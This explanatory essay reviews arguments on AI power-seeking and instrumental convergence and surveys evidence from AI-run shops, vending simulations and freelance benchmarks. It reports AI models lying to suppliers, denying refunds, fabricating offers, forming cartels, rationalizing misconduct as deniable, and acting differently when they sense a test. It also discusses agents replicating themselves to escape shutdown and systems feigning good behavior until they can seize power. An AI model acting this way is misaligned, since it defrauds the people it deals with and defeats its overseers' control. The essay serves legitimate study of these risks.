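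Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must not change the probability, so the distribution favors no outcome. The distribution must not rule out any region of possible utilities. And the chance that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes must be zero. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if an agent with such a utility function is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1.

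Money can meet even the strongest of these standards. Suppose an agent without money faces three equally likely outcomes. With money, it could move up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would prefer to have the money, because it could make an outcome it likes more likely at the expense of one it likes less. It would even take a risk to get the money. If the outcomes are worth 1, 1/2 and 0 to the agent, its expected utility is 0.5 without money and 0.6 with it. It should therefore accept a gamble that gives it either the money or the worst outcome, as long as the chance of the worst outcome is below one in six.

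A resource that helps with only some outcomes, such as a voucher for a single shop, supports a weaker conclusion. Some agents would want it and the rest would be indifferent, so a random agent is more likely than not to take it but isn't certain to. Tarsney concedes that both cases are idealized because real choices nearly always involve giving something up. An agent that spends a week earning money can't spend that week on its task, so having the money and having the week each offer some lotteries that the other doesn't.

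To compare such positions, Tarsney tries looking only at how much influence an agent has, ignoring which outcomes it can influence. This extends the ranking somewhat, but Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair of positions. A case with four outcomes shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, giving that outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of both positions for two kinds of agent, counting an acceptable outcome as 1 and an unacceptable one as 0.

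| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can triple the weight of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: accepts three of the four | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: accepts only one of the four | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of getting the only outcome it values. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals cannot tell which position it would prefer. A real agent might face the same choice between backup storage, which guards against losing its work, and access to a specialized database, which makes a breakthrough more likely. Both are resources, and the thesis cannot be used to predict which one the agent would pick.

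Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Such agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. In a world more like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from controlling everything and pursuing power is risky, Tarsney thinks convergence may predict relatively little. The exception could arguably apply on a small scale, though. If everything an agent cares about happens on one company's servers, an administrator's password would give it nearly absolute power over those outcomes.

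An agent can gain power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Computing power is different, because a processor busy with one agent's work is unavailable for anyone else's.

### What random desires do and do not favor

Gallow also assumes random desires but finds less reason to expect an agent to pursue resources. The paper concerns Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent. Gallow assumes that an observer has the same estimate of how much Sia values each possible world, considers values above and below that estimate equally likely, and learns nothing about her liking for one world from her liking for another. Under these assumptions, if Sia faces a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer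 either, even if one is to rent a thousand servers and the other is to do without them.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree about resources largely because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, an agent that acquires money and never uses it can end up with the same outcomes as one that never acquired any, so free money can't leave it worse off. Gallow's outcomes are possible worlds, which include what Sia did along the way. She might, for example, want to calculate digits of pi and resent every minute spent on anything else, including acquiring a faster computer.

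That is a fair reminder that acquiring something can be unwelcome in itself. But Gallow's third assumption also gives Sia very peculiar desires. Learning that she loves a world with 3,600 living trees would tell us nothing about how she feels about an almost identical world in which one tree is slightly taller. The tree planter, the translator and the drug tester all judge worlds by shared features, such as the number of surviving trees, and care little about how those came about. Money is useful to such agents. If training produces mostly goals like theirs, Gallow's even odds probably understate how likely AI systems are to pursue resources.

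Even random desires produce three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with one certain result has the value of that result, which might be very high or very low, while an option with many possible results has their average value, which tends to lie nearer the middle. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, so it is more likely to be one with a certain result. The bias can be mild. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that in any one-off choice among three options, each has at least a 25% chance, so none can have more than 50%.

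Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. This may understate the case for money, since people often save it to make their future more predictable. A bias toward leaving less to chance could well work against acquiring technology or improving Sia's own mind, because the effects of both are hard to foresee.

Sia is also biased toward choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose she sees one of five prizes each day and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favorite only one time in five, so she will probably wait. Turner and colleagues' theorem uses the same arithmetic, but Gallow warns against reading it as a wish to survive. In another game, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many further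 choices and the safe option leads to none, so Sia is more likely to play if her desires are random. An agent could have a similar reason to spend its savings, if spending them led to more decisions than keeping them.

The remaining bias is toward keeping her present desires, at least in many simple decisions. If Sia changes what she wants, her later self may choose something she would now consider worse. Gallow regards this as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

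All three biases concern only what is more likely than the alternatives, and something can be more likely than each alternative but still improbable. Gallow concludes that the biases alone do not show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. Gallow also assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and suggests that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than something else.

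### From useful resources to catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would let them do. The argument does not rely on random goals or perfect maximizers. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

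1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways on a large scale, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
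5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The case for the second premise is that planning and awareness of the world are useful in many jobs. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialized programs might do those jobs just as well, which looks less likely now that companies sell general-purpose agents. The third premise draws on the problems with proxies and misdirected goals. But developers would only need a system to behave well in the situations it actually meets, rather than in every conceivable one, and they could make this easier by limiting its abilities and monitoring it.

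Instrumental convergence links misaligned goals to power-seeking. Carlsmith's version covers only systems that already plan in pursuit of goals their designers would not want. Such systems will by default have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any plan. An AI that manages an electrical grid and wrongly cuts off one of two towns during storms is misaligned and may do a lot of harm, but it isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out how to keep electricity flowing to its preferred town.

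Carlsmith supports the fifth premise by pointing to competition. If safe systems are more expensive or less capable, cautious developers fall behind careless ones, and the failures could continue even as everyone sees them getting worse. One objection to the sixth premise is that the AIs might build a good future themselves. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would lead them to the right values, and does not want people to lose control by accident, even if sharing power with AIs eventually proves to be the right choice.

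The first three probabilities multiply to about 21%. Carlsmith put the whole argument at roughly 5% in April 2021, which implies about a one-in-four chance for the last three premises together. He raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable and says they are lower bounds, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises is false. An agent could take a few thousand dollars that nobody meant it to have and do far less damage than the fourth premise describes, so Thorstad may be right about catastrophe even if unrequested acquisition is common.

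Carlsmith and Gallow disagree less about costs than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith agrees that most people have no good reason to spend their lives building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. People seldom seek great wealth partly because it is so hard to get, and an AI with more ability or better opportunities might find it much easier. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs shrink as intelligence grows requires assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only half right. How much an agent minds spending a week on fundraising depends on its desires, but the number of weeks it needs and its chance of failing depend on its skill.

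Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and accepts that it could be false of the systems people build. Developers will presumably train AIs not to grab power where anyone can see it, and this might teach the AIs never to consider such plans. The grid system could then scheme to favor one town without ever considering hacking. Carlsmith would welcome this but suspects it is hard to arrange, because the system would have to plan intelligently about everything else while consistently overlooking a useful step it could recognize. Similarly, most people rarely consider murder, though it would seldom serve their aims anyway.

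### Boxes, keys and a cure for cancer

Carlsmith's best example of a trained system acquiring resources comes from a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained two teams of agents in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave neither team any reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room. The seekers then learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside with them. In another version of the game, the hiders locked up every block and ramp before the seekers could reach them.

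This is a very simple form of own-account acquisition. It also adds a motive missing from the tree planter example. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp and took it only because their opponents could use it. Still, the experiment is limited as evidence about AI in general. It seems to have been a test of whether agents would learn to use tools, so the designers had supplied tools worth using and did not try to discourage the agents from taking them. The agents had also played the same game many times, and may have learned what worked without planning anything. An agent that finds an unguarded bank account for the first time has no such practice to rely on, and has to work out for itself what the money could do.

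Training can also produce hoarding that has no instrumental purpose. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. To an observer, it would look as if the agent were stocking up for later, but it was no longer collecting keys in order to use them. An instrumentally rational agent would stop once another key no longer helped, but this one had no such reason to stop. Thorstad attributes such cases to very simple systems and doubts that a language model trained on most areas of human knowledge would make the same mistake.

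Thorstad tried a version of this question on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already far from the best available. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors to test treatments sooner. Thorstad asked the model to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and replied that its purpose would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

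The exchange shows that the model understood what a reasonable person would mean by the instruction. Carlsmith had argued several years earlier that the main difficulty is getting advanced systems to pursue what people want, since they will probably need to understand it well to be useful at all. A single conversation cannot settle whether a model would pursue it, particularly when the question draws attention to the harm and the model only has to answer, not act.

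A better test would give a language model a task and leave spare computing power or an open account within its reach, without mentioning resources. In one version the resource would help with the task, and in the other it would be useless. A model that took the resource in both versions would resemble the key collector, while one that took it only when it helped would behave as the pursuit claim predicts. A model that took it in neither version would be harder to interpret because, as Carlsmith points out, a system with long-term goals could have reason to behave well for a long time, until it judged that an open attempt to gain power was worth the risk of getting caught.

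## Shops run by AI: Project Vend and Vending-Bench

In the best-known experiments on AI and money, an agent runs a shop and is told to make a profit. Because the acquisition is assigned, the earnings indicate how capable agents are but not whether they gather resources on their own initiative. Shops also present opportunities to cheat that the instructions don't mention. Omohundro's chess robot would take any that helped it reach its goal, so it matters to the instrumental convergence argument whether real models move from permitted methods to forbidden ones without being told to. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses.

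### A refrigerator in Anthropic's office

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. It could search the web, write to suppliers, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler. Claudius's emails did not reach anyone outside the experiment.

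The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

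Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to please. If so, Claudius resembles the agents with several goals that Thorstad discusses, though it seems to have given away its profits more from habit than from principle.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes what happened after the partners switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. It still had to go through a person to pay for anything. The business spread to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

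Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds, so Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than Cash did.

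Some of the remaining errors would have broken the law. Claudius and Cash were ready to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to watch for shoplifters, well below California's minimum wage. The agents apparently made these plans out of ignorance. Cash dropped the onion deal when it learned of the law, whereas an agent that put profit above the law would have looked for a way around it.

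Outsiders also found the shop easy to exploit. Anthropic lent the set-up to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, and Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes the newspaper's report that the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to the startup's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

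In the first report, Anthropic observed that more autonomous AIs might one day have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Neither report describes Claudius trying to get money or compute for itself, but it had little opportunity because people handled its purchases.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, before Project Vend began. Early models had trouble staying sensible over long runs. According to Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast with Andon Labs' founders, a Claude model once tried to report the simulation's $2 daily fee to the FBI.

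In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a simulated year. It must pay the $2 fee every day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments. It finds suppliers by searching the web, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales vary with the price, the day, the season and the weather. Some suppliers ask absurd prices or change the deal after agreeing to it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that, under the instructions, payments are irreversible, the model is charged for the text it generates, and it should expect no help from a user. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

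The score is based only on the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. An agent that cared only about its score would closely resemble Omohundro's chess robot, except that it would pursue dollars instead of wins. A model may care about other things too, so its conduct is worth watching.

Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of just over $8,000 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, as Futurism reported. By late July, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Excluding starting cash, the best model earned about a sixth as much.

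Newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a worthless "membership". It often left the machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum. At the maximum, it generated about five times as much reasoning, which Andon Labs suspects filled its working memory and made it condense its notes and forget things more often. The argument that AI systems will seek resources usually assumes that an agent can benefit from extra compute, but Opus 4.8 evidently did not benefit from using more compute for longer reasoning.

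### Rivals on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models operate vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade, send money and report rivals to management. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest drink, so the models soon face the kind of price competition that tempts real firms to form cartels.

In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs but saw them only under human pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and, once the others had agreed, cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, summarizing a TechCrunch article).

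Suppose three vending machines have agreed to charge $2.15 a drink, and 300 people a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three keep the agreement, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65 a day. If one charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it sells all 300 and makes $192. But if its rivals permanently cut their prices to cost the next day, it makes no further profit, and by the third day it would have made more by keeping the agreement. Undercutting is therefore more profitable only if the rivals are slow to notice or soon raise their prices again.

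Sol won the round with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Vending Times also gives Opus 5 a balance of $11,182 in this competition, but that is its score from playing alone. The day after the round, according to TechFeed, Anthropic presented Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

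Breaking a price-fixing agreement is an odd sort of misconduct, because customers benefit. The agreement itself would be illegal for real American firms, and Sol proposed it without being told to.

### What "whatever it takes" covers

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 are to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" by the end of the simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted this broadly. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes how it agreed to refund a customer and then reconsidered. Claude World quotes the model's review of the year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it was also buying from competitors. In another message, which Inc. reproduces, it cited lower offers from other distributors,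 which Andon Labs says the model made up. In the Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a cartel.

The instructions did not suggest lying to suppliers or withholding refunds. The model worked out for itself, or had already learned, that these methods could serve the goal. One could read "whatever it takes" as permission, and a model might regard the simulation as a game like poker, in which people who are honest elsewhere may bluff. But a shop manager given the same instruction would not normally take it to cover fraud.

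Models often recognize that they are in a simulation, which makes their conduct harder to interpret, because a model that thinks nobody will lose anything may behave quite differently toward a real customer. The philosopher Henry Shevlin told Sky News that today's models have a good grasp of what and where they are, including when somebody is testing them. Opus 4.8 reasoned that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim" before it joined a cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

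But the simulation cannot fully explain this behavior. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement and reasoned that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs found that Fable 5 rationalized misconduct this way more than any other model the startup had tested.

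In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was also the only model to start a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the results are suggestive but not firm evidence that Fable 5 is more prone to collude.

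The models gave different reasons for declining to cheat. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused because ethics and integrity mattered more than a short-term gain. Sonnet 4.5 was following a rule it appeared to care about, whereas Opus 4.8 was weighing the likely punishment, as the agent in the four-bit universe does once there is a court. Opus 4.8 would therefore have less reason to refuse if it thought nobody was watching.

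Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy a behavior is to detect, since soft deception is harder to spot than outright fraud. An equally plausible explanation is that its training data contained many clear condemnations of insurance fraud and fewer of bluffing about a competitor's prices.

The behavior closest to the instrumental convergence thesis is probably Fable 5's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer. The model described this as a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Its instructions were to make money and did not mention controlling others, so the model chose control as an instrumental goal. But this is also an ordinary business strategy that a language model would have encountered many times in training,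 and it served an assigned goal throughout.

The results from 2026 are mixed on whether cheating raises the final balance, so it is not obvious that models cheat because it works.

| Model | Reported conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lied to suppliers, kept refunds, organized a cartel | Beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in the solo test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds | Still had the best solo score in early June; lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
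| GPT-5.5 | Declined every cartel in five runs | Beat Opus 4.7, and later Opus 4.8, in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models | Far below Opus 4.7 in the solo test |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier | Below Opus 4.7 in the solo test; last of three in the Arena |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a price floor and undercut it | First of three in the Arena |
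| Claude Opus 5 | Broke 11 agreements with rivals | Best solo score in July; second of three in the Arena |

*GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) bases its account of the win on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who praised GPT-5.5's "clean tactics" but was not a neutral source. Andon Labs' later runs support that account, since GPT-5.5 refused to collude and finished ahead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less, mainly because it fell for scams, bargained badly and overpriced its drinks, and apparently not because of its honesty.

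Andon Labs thinks models misbehave when their training has rewarded it. That would help explain why Fable 5 colluded so often for so little benefit. It may have been repeating what had worked before, like the agents that learned to lock up ramps in hide-and-seek, without working out whether colluding would help.

### Shops with rent to pay

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of shops open to the public, and so far they have lost money. In mid-April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, then running on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, while human baristas made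 the coffee. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed these purchases on the limited amount of text the model could consider at once, which made it forget earlier orders.

By May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, according to AJC's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time costs, so the early loss did not necessarily mean the business was failing. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports worse figures from later on, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the café's takings did not exceed the cost of running the model.

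Mona's decision to stop ordering fresh food may explain some of this. It made the change over the summer after noticing that unsold pastries were going in the trash. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese press account, describes lunchtime customers asking for food and walking out. Andon Labs had by then moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Reducing waste is a sensible instrumental goal for a café, but Mona pursued it well past the point where it helped. The agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests made a similar mistake.

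The larger experiment is Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that opened on April 1, 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna, which runs on Claude models, chose the merchandise, which includes candles, snacks and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It also conducted about 20 job interviews and arranged a security system. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, and software alerts the company if Luna departs from its instructions. As the store's owner, Andon Labs would keep any profit.

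Luna calculated early on that the store needed about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. After five months it had taken in around $20,000, or roughly $130 a day. Just over $60,000 of the $100,000 budget was left, according to *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) on the German trade site etailment, and the AI alone had cost about $20,000, as much as the store's entire revenue. World Journal's *AI管理商店 最後人類員工也被炒了* likewise puts the loss at $40,000 by mid-August. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the store was down $62,000, but that may be the amount left rather than the amount lost.

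Many new boutiques lose money in their first months, and the founders say they opened this one to learn what agents can do, but Luna made some basic errors. It charged $48 for a book that regularly sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the store. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its attendance policy and recommended firing the employee only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

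According to the OECD incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna also lied about store actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. The entry is an AI-generated summary with little detail, and it does not connect the lies to any attempt to make money.

In July, Luna was running on Fable 5, the same model that formed cartels in nine of 12 simulations. When an employee opened the store 91 minutes late that month, Luna recorded "no issue". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was pleased by Luna's kindness to its staff but noted that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests. Fable 5 may have behaved differently in the store because its instructions were milder, it managed real workers, a company monitored its messages, or no rival shopkeepers wrote to it about prices. Andon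 Labs could test the effect of the store's instructions by using them in the simulation and seeing whether the cartels disappear.

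## Paid online work and the agent that covers its own costs

Andon Labs' shops had to pay for rent, stock and staff before they could make a profit. An agent that works online needs little besides a model, a computer and a customer, so freelance work looks like an easier way to earn money. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue covers its running costs. They also discuss how such an agent might use its income to copy itself onto new servers, so that no single company could easily shut it down.

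### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the terms on the right are its costs over the same period. C_inf covers running the AI model (inference), C_tool covers outside software and services, C_cloud covers rented computers and storage, C_tx covers transaction fees, and C_retry covers work wasted on failures.

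Failed attempts can easily be the agent's largest cost. Suppose a job pays $100, an attempt costs the agent $5, and clients pay only for work they accept. If they accept 2.5% of attempts, the agent makes 40 attempts on average for each payment, so it spends $200 to earn $100 and loses $2.50 per attempt. At 10% acceptance, it spends $50 to earn $100 and gains $5 per attempt. The break-even rate is 5%, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the price of the job.

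An agent that meets the condition can still run out of money, because the condition covers only expected revenue. With 10% acceptance and $100 in hand, it can afford 20 attempts, and there is a 12% chance that clients reject all of them. With $500, the chance of running out before the first payment is almost zero. A self-funding agent therefore benefits from savings whatever work it does.

The formula has no term for human labor. If someone earning $30 an hour spent ten minutes checking each attempt, that would add $5 per attempt and eliminate the profit at 10% acceptance. The omission makes sense for the agents Qu and colleagues have in mind, which run without continuing human help, but most of today's agents need some. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) points out that a person still holds the legal identity, bank account or cryptographic keys behind whatever an agent does. Xu proposes that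 agents should earn cryptocurrency and spend it directly on compute, which would remove the need for a bank.

### Real projects without real clients

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much freelance work agents can do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and buying samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, including animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60, though half cost $200 or less.

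The agent gets the brief and the input files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators then compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found that 46% of the agents' work was of poor quality and 36% was incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client wanted. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

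The rate has risen very quickly since then. By the middle of 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this improvement may have come from better working conditions, since agents now had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized their drafts. The latest figure is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes this figure from the comparisons that Anthropic published with the model on November 9, 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about half as high as Fable 5.2.

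A success rate on the index is only a rough guide to what an agent could earn. It may understate earnings, because the evaluators hold agents to a professional standard, and a client who pays $20 instead of $200 might accept worse work. But the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. For each task, a person had already worked out what to make and gathered the necessary files. An agent looking for work would have to persuade a client to hire it and then do that preparation itself.

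### What agents have earned

Mazeika and colleagues added up the original prices of the projects that each agent completed. Manus completed six projects worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of a possible $143,991. They averaged about $287, less than half the average for all the projects, so Manus tended to succeed on the cheaper ones. No client paid Manus anything, and people had already done the projects before the agents attempted them. Qu and colleagues nonetheless cite the index as an example of agents completing freelance projects on Upwork.

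Notional earnings can still show whether an agent would break even. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index's leaderboard, gives a spending limit of $30 per project for the early tests. Manus's notional earnings were about $7 per attempt, so it would have broken even only if it typically spent less than a quarter of the limit. The Center for AI Safety later raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. The table shows each agent's expected earnings per attempt, assuming the projects it completed were of average value.

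| Agent | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

These revenues are probably too high, since Manus averaged $7, not $16. The costs are also too high, because the Center chose limits that agents would rarely reach. It is therefore unclear whether the models of mid-2026 would have made a profit. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8, but it could also spend three times as much, so the more capable model was not necessarily more profitable.

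Fable 5.2 comes closer to a clear profit. On projects of average price, it could earn an average of $261 per attempt, well above even the $150 limit. If it succeeded only on projects as cheap as those Manus completed, it could earn an average of $119 and would have to spend less than that to make a profit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price cut to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text. At those prices, $5 buys at most 125,000 output tokens, which would be enough for many short jobs but probably not for an animation that takes a professional several days.

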